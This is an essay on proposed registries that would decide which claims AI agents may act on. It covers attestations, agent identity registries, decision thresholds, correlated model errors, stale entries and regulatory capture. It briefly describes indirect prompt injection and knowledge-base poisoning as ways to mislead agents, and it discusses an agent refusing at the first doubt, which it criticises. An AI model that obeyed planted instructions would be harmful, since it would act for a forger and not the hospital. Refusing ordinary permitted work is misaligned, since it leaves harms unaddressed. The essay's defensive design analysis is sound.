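# Central registries that decide which claims AI agents may act on

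## What a claim registry for AI agents would do

A claim registry for AI agents is a maintained list of the claims, kinds of claim or sources that agents may act on. An AI agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering, paying, prescribing or changing records, rather than only answering questions. Agents act on claims they get from people, documents and other programs, such as that a supplier has a new bank account, that a manager has approved an invoice, or that a drug works for a certain illness. Some of these claims are wrong, and occasionally someone has written one to deceive. A registry would shift part of the decision about what to believe from the agent to an official or delegated body, the keeper, which decides what to add to the list and what to remove.

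Nobody seems to run such a general registry yet. Narrower lists, such as fact-checking databases, platforms' content blocklists, and clinical guidelines, already guide people and software. Several technical proposals from 2026 would require agents to produce evidence before they act.

### One recall notice, step by step

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to manage its stock. The pharmacy receives an email saying that the maker of a blood thinner has recalled batch H2207 because of contamination, and that the pharmacy should pull the batch and order replacements from a supplier named in the email.

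The agent first has to separate the email's one claim of fact (the maker has recalled the batch) from its two instructions. *NAQD Env* (2026), a test of whether language models withdraw from planned actions when the basis for them disappears, similarly distinguishes evidential premises (whether a fact has support) from authorizational premises (whether someone has granted permission). Even if the recall is genuine, it would not permit the agent to spend money with a supplier that the hospital has never used.

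Next the agent identifies the claim type, which is a class of statements that share a subject, a source and a kind of support. "Recall notice signed by the drug regulator" and "recall mentioned in an unsigned email" are different claim types, even when both concern the same batch in the same words. The agent then looks up the claim type in the registry. Suppose the registry lets agents lock stock on the basis of a signed notice from the regulator but has no entry for unsigned emails. The agent may not act on the email, but it has good reason to look for a claim it can act on.

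So the agent queries the regulator's recall feed for an attestation, which is a signed statement by a named body that a particular fact holds. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it, an attestation is something the other party can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". The agent checks that the signature is valid, that the drug and batch number match what is on the shelf, and that the notice is still in force.

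The pharmacy agent also has to check that the signer is entitled to issue recalls. Trust Over IP's *ToIP Announces Public Review 02 of the Trust Registry Query Protocol*, from an industry group that writes standards for digital credentials, uses a mobile driving licence from California as an example. After verifying the signature, the verifier still needs to know that the issuer really is the state's motor vehicle department. The group's *ToIP Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (2026) gives software a standard way to ask a registry whether an authority has authorised a particular body to take a particular action, such as issuing licences. The pharmacy agent would ask whether the signer is authorised to issue recalls.

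If everything checks out, the agent locks the batch and records why. If the feed shows no such recall, it leaves the stock alone. If the feed is down, or the notice is for a neighbouring batch, it asks a pharmacist. An agent that instead refuses at the first sign of doubt, discarding the email as unsigned without checking the regulator's feed, may leave a contaminated drug on the shelf. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, sets the standard of "investigated non-action", which requires an agent to gather evidence showing why it should not act before it stops.

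A false rejection is a refusal to act on a true claim, and a false acceptance is acting on a false one, as when a hoax leads an agent to lock a hospital's only supply of a blood thinner. The support required for an entry should depend on how the harms from the two errors compare.

### Claims, claim types and sources

A keeper could fill its list with single claims, such as "the maker has recalled batch H2207". The agent would then only need to match a batch number, but the keeper would have to rule on every recall, and do so quickly. A recall issued at 7:00 would have to be on the list before the email arrives at 7:40.

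If the registry lists types of claims, its keeper doesn't have to race to add each new claim. The keeper decides once that a signed notice from the regulator is enough to justify locking stock, and the regulator then supplies the facts about particular batches, so the keeper doesn't need to know about H2207. But the agent has to sort each incoming claim into the right type, and a language model can get this wrong.

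Listing sources is coarser still, and the closest technical proposal to a claim registry does this. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) describes a registry in which each entry holds a source's public key, its subject ("pharmacology", "legal-records"), the institutional basis of its authority, the certificate's dates of validity and an address for checking whether the certificate is still valid. Certificates should last a year at most, and renewal requires a fresh audit. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 2 September 2026.

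Bondar would certify sources but not content, to avoid "semantic laundering", which *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines formally. Roughly, a weakly supported statement passes through a component of a system and is then treated as strongly supported, although no step has added an observation or a sound inference. In the hospital, for example, a clerk might copy the recall rumour from the email into the stock database, where a second agent reads it and treats it as a record because the database is usually reliable. Bondar argues that a body that certifies content would become another such component. It would have to decide where one statement ends and the next begins, pick a standard wording, and rate the support. At high volume the rating would become a formality, and the "certified" label would then make weakly supported statements look strongly supported.

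This objection is serious for registries of single claims but less serious for registries of claim types, where the keeper judges a channel and never rates individual statements. It is also a bigger problem for source lists than the draft acknowledges. One of Bondar's example entries under the health authority is PubMed, the US index of medical papers, which includes excellent, poor and retracted trials. A certificate shows that an answer came from PubMed, but an agent deciding on a treatment needs to know more than that. Bondar concedes the general point and puts wrong data from a registered source outside the design's scope.

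Whatever it lists, a registry can be either a positive list, which permits only what is on it, or a negative list, which forbids only what is on it. A positive list blocks any claim that its keeper has never considered, while a negative list lets it through. A slow keeper therefore produces false rejections with a positive list and false acceptances with a negative one. Bondar's registry is a strict positive list that gives zero weight to any answer without a valid certificate, so it would also give zero weight to a nurse's unsigned note that a vial looks cloudy.

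Some faults affect the list as a whole. A consensus error is a false claim that the relevant experts or authorities believe, or a true one that they reject, and a keeper who follows them will copy the error. Entrenchment occurs when listing a claim makes an error in it harder to find or correct, for instance because agents stop doing the things that would expose it. Capture occurs when a government, an industry or a faction controls or distorts the keeper's decisions for its own ends. A drug maker, for example, might well prefer a registry that is slow to accept recalls. Update latency is the time between the evidence changing and the registry's users acting on the change. People who no longer trust a keeper can create a fork, a rival version that starts from a copy of the list.

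### Registries of agents

Several current proposals use "registry" to mean a record of agents' identities rather than of claims. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, April 2026), another Internet-Draft, which expired in October, would give each agent a permanent identity and, where possible, tie it to a physical security chip. Anyone who wanted a thousand false identities at the higher trust levels would then have to buy a thousand devices. The structure copies the internet's domain name system, with one authority for policy, operators that keep the databases, and competing registrars that enrol agents.

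Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". It could confirm that the recall email came from the wholesaler's purchasing agent, the same agent that wrote last month. It would not show whether the batch is contaminated, since an honest agent with a verified identity can still pass on a mistake. A claim registry would still need something like this registry, because listing a source as trusted is useless if anyone can pose as that source.

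### The case for a registry

The most immediate argument for a registry is that it would help protect agents against forgery. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that language models remain highly susceptible to planted text. An attacker can put misleading data into the knowledge bases that a model consults, or hide instructions in a document that the model retrieves, which is called indirect prompt injection. The recall email could carry either. Teaching the agent to read more suspiciously helps only to a degree, because a good forgery is convincing. A signature check doesn't depend on how convincing the email is, because the forger would need the regulator's private key to pass it. Even with this check, planted text could still lead the agent to request the wrong action or file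 the claim under the wrong type.

An agent also has to notice that something needs checking. *BlindToChange* (2026) gives an example with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low effort setting. A user planning a summit on the German car industry asked for current state leaders from environmentally focused parties who had supported subsidies for combustion engines. Winfried Kretschmann had left office as head of government in Baden-Württemberg on 13 May 2026. The model searched for his views on subsidies without checking who now led the state, and recommended him as the serving premier. Yet it answered correctly when asked directly whether he still held the post. One run shows only that this can happen, but a compulsory lookup would prevent this sort of lapse because the check would no longer depend on the model recognizing the need for it.

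In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, Alqithami (2026) warns that agents which deliberate together may treat agreement, confidence, prestige or the size of a majority as evidence, and so converge on a false conclusion with high confidence. Alqithami proposes a public contract, fixed in advance, that separates what agents may say to each other from what may change their beliefs. A registry would impose a similar separation from outside the group. It would not count a recall rumour as attested just because forty agents had repeated it.

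Then there is equal treatment. Two hospitals that receive the same email but run different models may do different things with it, and neither could easily explain why. With a registry the rule exists before the case does, and the same attested facts lead to the same decision. People who think the rule wrong can find it and contest it. (The uniformity is only as good as the sorting of claims into types, which each agent still does for itself.)

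A registry would also give people somewhere to send complaints. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about education, where AI systems now judge whether a student has understood something. Teachers who make such judgements are subject to certification, review and appeal, but the AI systems are not, and when a model keeps misleading students about one concept, teachers cannot correct it. Similarly, if the pharmacy's agent wrongly trusts some class of notice, the hospital can complain to the vendor and wait for the next model. The trade publication Forkast reports a trend across jurisdictions towards placing primary liability on whoever puts an agent into use, so the hospital would be liable for a judgement it cannot inspect. With a registry, the hospital could see who made the entry, when and why, though it is unclear whether courts would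 hold the registry's keeper liable for its mistakes.

The last practical argument for a registry is that its users can share the cost of assessment. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that an AI assessment of one public figure's track record would cost somewhere between cents and hundreds of dollars. That may be too much for each reader to pay, but it makes sense when many readers reuse the result. Review by human experts costs far more, so sharing it saves more. To use an invented figure, if a panel of pharmacists and security specialists needs $200,000 to assess the channels through which recalls arrive, the cost across 2,000 hospitals is $100 each. A start-up that sells its agent to six clinics could never afford to commission such a review, and would probably go without one if there were no registry.

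These arguments rest on an older one about authority, which explains why a registry might bind agents and not merely advise them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the "track-record" argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two lowers accuracy towards your own level. Lange, who is writing about people deferring to AI, rejects this argument because authorities miss things that less expert people happen to know, and people who defer completely can't notice when the authority has gone bad. Lange would instead give the authority's verdict great weight but treat it as one reason among others. On this view, people should withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the authority's proven field, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority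 disagrees, or when they have evidence that the authority plausibly never considered.

Those exceptions are sensible for a pharmacist but harder to accept for an agent, because someone could use a forged email to convince the agent that it has evidence the regulator has not considered, and so get it to override the registry. But an agent that may never override the registry will repeat the registry's mistakes. Sending the exceptions to a person helps with both problems, as long as there are few of them.

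### How near the current proposals come

The most developed design restricts an agent's actions but not its beliefs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases this design on how institutions govern doctors, judges and financial officers. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, a doctor needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), each from a separate authority, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning beforehand.

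In the software version the agent plans freely but has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. It works as a courier:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central program, the hub, issues a random identifier for that one request and returns the list of attestations that the action needs.
2. The agent visits the independent services that can vouch for each condition. Each service checks its own condition and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
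3. The agent hands the attestations to the hub, which checks every signature against keys it already holds, confirms that the identifier matches, rejects anything expired and looks for gaps. It then applies a fixed rule to the attested facts, and the default answer is no.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. Either way it adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

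In the prescribing example, the rule requires a clear interaction check, a valid DEA licence and a patient who is at least 18. A controlled substance needs a further authorisation. If the patient has come from another hospital, the hub also requires its own signed receipt showing that the release of the medical records, an earlier governed action, went through. Under a similar rule in the pharmacy, "lock batch H2207" might require a recall attestation from the regulator and a stock attestation from the hospital's inventory system. The identifier would stop the agent from reusing last week's recall for this week's batch.

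Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub can verify that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A licence may lapse between the check and the action, so attestations of facts that can change abruptly need short expiry times. A harmful plan can consist of steps that each pass the hub's checks. Collecting several attestations may take more time than routine work justifies. The paper includes a proof-of-concept program and two worked examples, but gives no figures on how often such a hub would block something it should have allowed.

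Salfeld-Nebgen presents the model as spreading trust across many attesters, so that no gatekeeper supplies the whole basis for a decision. This is true of the facts, but somebody still decides which actions count as high-risk, which attestations each one needs and whose keys the hub accepts. Writing those decisions down produces a positive list of claim types, and whoever maintains that list is keeping a registry. Salfeld-Nebgen holds the deploying organisation responsible for the correctness of the rule, so each hospital would keep its own small registry unless an outside body kept one for all of them.

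Bondar's draft intervenes earlier, when the agent reads. A mandatory layer between the agent and every outside source looks the source up in the registry, checks the signature on each answer, and discards whatever fails before it enters the agent's reasoning. Bondar asks for the strictest of the draft's four levels for medical decision support. That level also guards against a loop in which an agent writes something to a registered source, queries the source, and gets its own words back with a valid signature. Bondar checked the design with a tool that searches every state a system can reach. The search covered 286 states and found no such loop when agents could not influence the sources, but the loop appeared in three steps once that restriction was removed.

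Marchal and colleagues propose broader infrastructure in less detail. Agents would carry verifiable credentials, content would carry a signed history of who made it and under whose authority, and agents would log their exchanges in a standard form. When two trustworthy agents disagree, a third could examine both logs and decide between them. The nearest thing to a claim registry in the proposal is the "knowledge sanctuary", a protected collection of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and heritage organisations maintain as a reference. Marchal and colleagues also call for public processes for correction and redress. They say that protecting shared knowledge might require some centralised moderation, but call this "fraught territory" because standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures.

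Forethought's sketches offer shared review of claims, but they are advisory and would not stop anyone from acting on a badly rated claim. "Reliability tracking" would score public figures and organisations on whether their past factual claims, predictions and promises held up. "Provenance tracing" would let anyone follow a claim back through its citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. Users could inspect and adjust the method. A binding registry could borrow a way of sharing authority from Li and colleagues, whose map of school knowledge has a trunk for what the experts agree on and branches for legitimate differences. Each item records who contributed it, the evidence for it, and when someone last validated it.

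### What governments have proposed

An English-language web search found no government that has proposed or adopted a general registry of claims for AI agents. The search did not cover sources in Chinese or other languages, so it could have missed a registry described only in those sources.

It did find registries of agents. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would create an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. Under the June discussion draft, independent bodies would vet the companies that sell agents, each agent would be linked to its human operator's identity, and the FTC could remove violators from the list (CyberScoop, *Warner bill would create federally vetted list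 for secure, trustworthy AI agents*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing when the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee, notes that it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction or is manipulated by a prompt injection. A registered agent could also still act on a false claim such as the recall hoax.

Other recent measures are less like a claim registry. Forkast reports that the US executive order of June 2026 on AI creates no separate category for agents. The European Union's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI cover how to classify systems of several agents but give agents no duties of their own.

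European identity law contains the closest official equivalent to a registry of claim types. In July 2025 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2025/1569, which sets rules on attestations for *EUDI Wallets*, the digital wallets that will hold Europeans' official documents. The Commission must publish a machine-readable catalogue of attributes, which are the types of fact that an attestation can confirm. Anyone asking to add an attribute must state who they are, what the attribute means, where to verify it and, where applicable, which law or administrative practice makes them an authoritative source. A second catalogue covers whole attestation schemes, including how issuers revoke attestations. When an issuer checks an attribute with the responsible public body, the reply contains only whether the attribute is confirmed and which body is responsible for the answer.

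This is close to the pharmacy agent's lookup, with a public keeper, defined types and named sources. But the catalogues contain no rules about what anyone may do once an attribute is verified. A claim registry would have to supply such a rule for each type it lists.

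## How one shared list changes errors, delay and learning

Even a signed claim can be false, so a registry needs a cut-off for deciding which claims agents may act on. The cut-off should depend on how much harm would come from accepting a false claim and from rejecting a true one.

### How sure an agent should be

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of acting if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. It pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

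p > C / (B + C)

If acting on a false claim costs nine times what acting on a true one saves, the agent should be more than 90% sure.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out a version for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It has two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. A pharmacy agent that can query the regulator's feed has the same three options. If the query costs t and always gives the right answer, querying is better than ignoring the email when p is above t/B, and better than locking the batch at once when p is below 1 − t/C. When t is small compared with B and C, querying is the best option for nearly every value of p. A registry therefore needs a "check first" verdict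 as well as "act" and "don't act".

Suppose two hospitals have no quick way to check unsigned recall emails, 40% of which are true, and that locking a contaminated batch is worth $20,000 to either hospital. (All figures are invented.) The city hospital has plenty of other stock, so locking a good batch costs it $200 in staff time, and locking is worthwhile if an email has more than about a 1% chance of being true. The remote hospital has only one batch, and locking it by mistake means transferring patients at a cost of $60,000, so its threshold is 75%. If the registry's keeper lists unsigned emails as good enough to act on, the remote hospital loses an average of $28,000 per email. If the keeper leaves them off, the city hospital forgoes an average of $7,880 per email. For any claim type that is true between 1% and 75% of the time, a single verdict is wrong for one of the two hospitals.

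Weather forecasters have faced this problem for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning forecasting system, uses a standard model in which a user either pays C to prepare for a storm or risks a loss of L. Preparing costs the same whether or not the storm comes, so B is L − C and the threshold simplifies to C/L. Typical ratios for severe weather range from about 0.01 to 0.2, a twentyfold difference. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) therefore scores thunderstorm forecasts separately for each decision threshold a user might have.

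Like the forecasters, a registry could publish how often each type of claim proves true and let each hospital apply its own threshold. The keeper would need to measure that rate for every type, which is much harder than getting a yes or no from a panel. Hospitals would also have to fix B and C in advance. Otherwise a forged email could get an agent to act just by exaggerating the danger of waiting.

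### A thousand agents, one mistake

Suppose 1,000 agents each judge the same claim, and each errs independently 2% of the time. On average 20 of them get it wrong, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the number will almost never pass 40. If they all instead follow a registry whose entries are wrong 1% of the time, the average falls to 10, but all 1,000 agents are wrong together on 1% of claims and none are wrong on the rest.

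If every error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the registry is better because it halves the number of errors. But suppose the drug's wholesaler keeps enough in reserve to replace 50 wrongly locked batches. The independent agents would almost never exhaust that reserve, whereas the registry would exhaust it on one claim in every hundred, leaving 950 hospitals short at once. The registry's errors are easier to catch, though. If a thousand hospitals lock the same good batch on the same morning, the mistake will be noticed within hours and one correction will fix them all, while 20 scattered mistakes may go unnoticed for months.

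The comparison so far flatters the agents, because agents built on language models don't err independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same fixed claims. They show that the chance of two models both accepting a false claim depends only on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

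p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In the models' text answers ρ averaged 0.25, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same claims. Put two models with 2% error rates into the formula and they err together 0.53% of the time, about 13 times as often as independent models would. For n agents with the same error rate p, the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This gives a fairer comparison:

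| Arrangement | Average number of agents wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents, each wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 4 |
| The same agents with errors correlated at 0.25 | 20 | 70 |
| One registry entry, wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 100 |

The registry therefore adds less shared error than a comparison with independent agents suggests. If all 1,000 agents run one model with the same settings, they already share something close to a registry, but it has no keeper who can receive complaints.

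Mixing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to read models' judgements from their internal activity. With the first, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8%. With the second, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, so the second row of the table may move closer to the third as agents improve.

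### What pooling expertise can do

The assumption that a registry errs half as often as its users needs support. The classic argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states his theorem for an odd number of equally competent voters who choose between two options, are each right more often than not, and vote independently. Each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with the probability approaching certainty. Nine independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 98% of the time. A registry's keeper could convene such a panel once for all its users.

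A panel of model judges is also weakened when its members make the same errors. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and its majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), to 21 model judges (n) whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, and gets about 2.6. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most 1/ρ, or 2.8. The 21-judge panel still outperformed each of its members. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one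 model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

Errors seem to be less correlated among people than among language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, nine people in that range count as between 2.6 and 5 independent votes. Nine experts who trained on the same textbooks may well count as fewer. By Condorcet's argument, a keeper would therefore do better to recruit reviewers with different training and sources, and to use people rather than language models. This applies only to how the keeper reaches a verdict, because agents that then follow the list add no independent votes.

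### When agents compete for the same thing

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared method *algorithmic monoculture*, after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked candidate who remains.

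If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often have chosen someone else, and under the paper's assumptions the first available choice from a separate ranking is better on average than the second choice from a shared one. A firm that switches to the algorithm also becomes a stronger rival, which hurts the other firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it.

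The theorem applies only partly to a claim registry. One hospital acting on a true recall doesn't stop others from acting on it too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a thousand separate judgments about batch H2207. It fits better when the hospitals all order replacements and the registry's list of credible suppliers sends every agent to the same warehouse. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the lost welfare in one such market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt another common objection, that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere.

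Shared errors are more worrying when agents make repeated decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in financial markets, where the agents' actions change the market they all respond to next, so shared errors can compound. Similarly, a false drug recall could cause a shortage, and other agents may respond by hoarding.

### Entries that go stale

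An entry can also be right when the keeper adds it and become wrong later. If 5% of a registry's 10,000 entries become wrong each year, that is 500 entries. If the keeper takes 180 days on average to correct each one, about 247 entries (500 × 180/365) are wrong at any time.

That is 2.5% of the list, which already exceeds the independent agents' 2% error rate before counting any entries that were wrong from the start. To keep stale entries below 1%, the keeper would have to correct them within 73 days on average. Agents without a registry also have stale beliefs, since a model's knowledge stops at its training date. A registry of claim types should go out of date more slowly than one of single claims, because a type such as "a signed notice from the regulator" stays reliable long after any particular recall has ended.

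The harm depends on how often agents use the bad entries. If agents act on each entry 40 times a day and a wrong action costs $5 on average, 247 stale entries cost about $49,000 a day, or $18 million a year. Cutting the delay to 18 days would cut the cost to $1.8 million a year. But the harm varies greatly between entries, so a keeper with few staff should watch the most-used ones first. An entry that agents use 10,000 times a day causes 20,000 wrong actions even if the keeper fixes it in two days, while one that they use once a day causes 730 in two years.

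On a positive list, the same delay keeps out new claims that should be on it. If 500 claims a year become credible and each takes 180 days to be added, agents are wrongly refusing to act on about 247 claims at any time, and these errors are harder to count.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Wrong refusals are harder to count because refusing to act often prevents anyone from finding out that the refusal was wrong. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees a candidate's performance only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions, explains that estimates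 of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only some patients receive the definitive diagnostic examination.

Suppose a treatment works for 80% of patients with some illness, the keeper believes it works for 50%, and the registry requires 60%. Agents never prescribe it, so no results arrive and the estimate stays at 50%. If the keeper instead lists a treatment that works for only 40%, agents prescribe it and the failures appear in patients' records. The keeper of a positive list is therefore more likely to discover false acceptances than false rejections. Even false acceptances may go unnoticed if every agent prescribes the listed treatment, because nobody can then compare its patients with others. The problem is milder for recalls, because laboratories will usually establish whether a batch was contaminated regardless of what the agents did.

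Disagreement among decision-makers makes it easier to learn what would have happened in refused cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might approve a case that another turns down. A strict judge never learns what the people refused bail would have done, but a lenient judge releases similar people, and the court can see what happens. When every agent must follow a single registry, no agent acts on a claim the registry rejects, so nobody sees the result. The registry can therefore entrench an error that separate hospital policies would have exposed, unless its keeper deliberately allows some trials.

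### Whether researchers should hear less from each other

A similar worry arises even when everyone shares all their evidence honestly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers comparing an old treatment with a new one that is better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it likely enough to try it, and by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. After all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, so nobody tries the new treatment again. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the group never returns to the better treatment. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would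 have run another experiment on the new treatment.

Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers, comparing those where everyone saw all the results with rings where each researcher saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of three to six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable.

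Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, which made the problem very hard. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished by 52.5%. The ring also helped larger groups less. At Zollman's original setting, 100 fully connected researchers found the better option in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average. A ring of 100 found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, samples are small and the options are nearly equal.

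Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, agrees that diversity has little value on easy problems. Diversity matters on hard problems, and several laboratory experiments found that groups sometimes search better when their members see less of each other's work. But a group can't count on its members to explore enough unprompted, because anyone who tries a doubtful option bears the risk alone, while the whole group shares the benefit.

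This suggests that a claim registry should treat subjects differently. Signed recall notices are probably far more reliable than unsigned emails, and thousands of cases a year would show the difference, so a shared verdict would do little to hinder learning. Two treatments with nearly equal success rates, each tested on a few dozen patients, are much closer to Zollman's setting. In such cases, a binding list could do more damage than full communication does in the models. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend continuing to share data and relying on stubborn or exploratory researchers to keep testing the less promising option, but a binding list would stop those researchers' agents from testing it.

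### When the keeper learns from the users

In the models above, researchers know where their evidence comes from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens without that knowledge, when a language model learns from its users' beliefs, the users learn from the model, and neither accounts for the feedback. When the model repeats the users' own opinions, they count them as new evidence and become more confident, and the model then learns that inflated confidence.

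In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people estimate a number, and each person takes a new, noisy measurement every round. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but above 1 everyone becomes ever more certain of a wrong number. New measurements don't correct this, because evidence accumulates steadily while the double-counted confidence grows exponentially. With 100 people, the group settles on a wrong number when both weights are just above 0.1.

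That threshold assumes the AI gives each extra person the same weight, which is why it is so low for a registry with thousands of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If a keeper splits a fixed total weight among all its users, the threshold no longer depends on how many there are. A keeper that uses only trials and audits, and gives no weight to users' opinions, creates no such loop.

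The paper also reports a simulation in which 100 agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four contested topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted a supposed expert, which was the same model summarising the agents' own opinions. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics. But the agents never received new evidence, so the simulation can't show how well such a consensus would survive contrary facts.

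Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of a further test pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't sure what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. I would not rely much on it alone, but a registry keeper who surveys doctors about current practice, when the doctors' software already follows the registry, would create the loop that the mathematics shows to be a risk.

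### What control of the list is worth

The discussion so far has assumed that the keeper makes only honest mistakes. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Firms seek to use the state's power to compel people to control who may enter their market. This may profit them more than a subsidy, which new competitors would soon arrive to share. Stigler's examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

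A positive list of credible claims controls entry similarly. Suppose a new drug could take $100 million a year in sales from an established one, but only if the registry accepts the claim that it works. Keeping the claim off the list protects $20 million of the older drug's sales if the list is advisory and 20% of buyers follow it, but $95 million if agents make 95% of purchases and follow it automatically. A company would therefore spend more to influence the list's keeper when buyers follow the list more automatically.

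The people who lose money from this have less reason to fight it. If the exclusion costs 2,000 hospitals $10,000 each, they lose $20 million in total, but no single hospital will spend $50,000 on an appeal to recover $10,000. Stigler's theory also suggests that resistance is more likely when the people who lose are a well-defined group. Vets were the only occupation in the study with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock licensed vets later. Large hospital groups or insurers might similarly be organised enough to challenge a keeper.

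Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on Stigler's article, think his theory exaggerates business power. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries, and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. They add that Stigler's data fit innocent explanations. He attributed heavier truck limits in states with longer rail hauls to weaker opposition from the railways, but those states may have had fewer people living near the roads. Officials may also care about their agency's mission. Capture of a claim registry is therefore a risk that grows with the stakes, and it could happen without anyone bribing the keeper. A company might only need to pay for the studies that the keeper reads, while its excluded rival struggles to gather evidence because patients' agents never prescribe its new drug.

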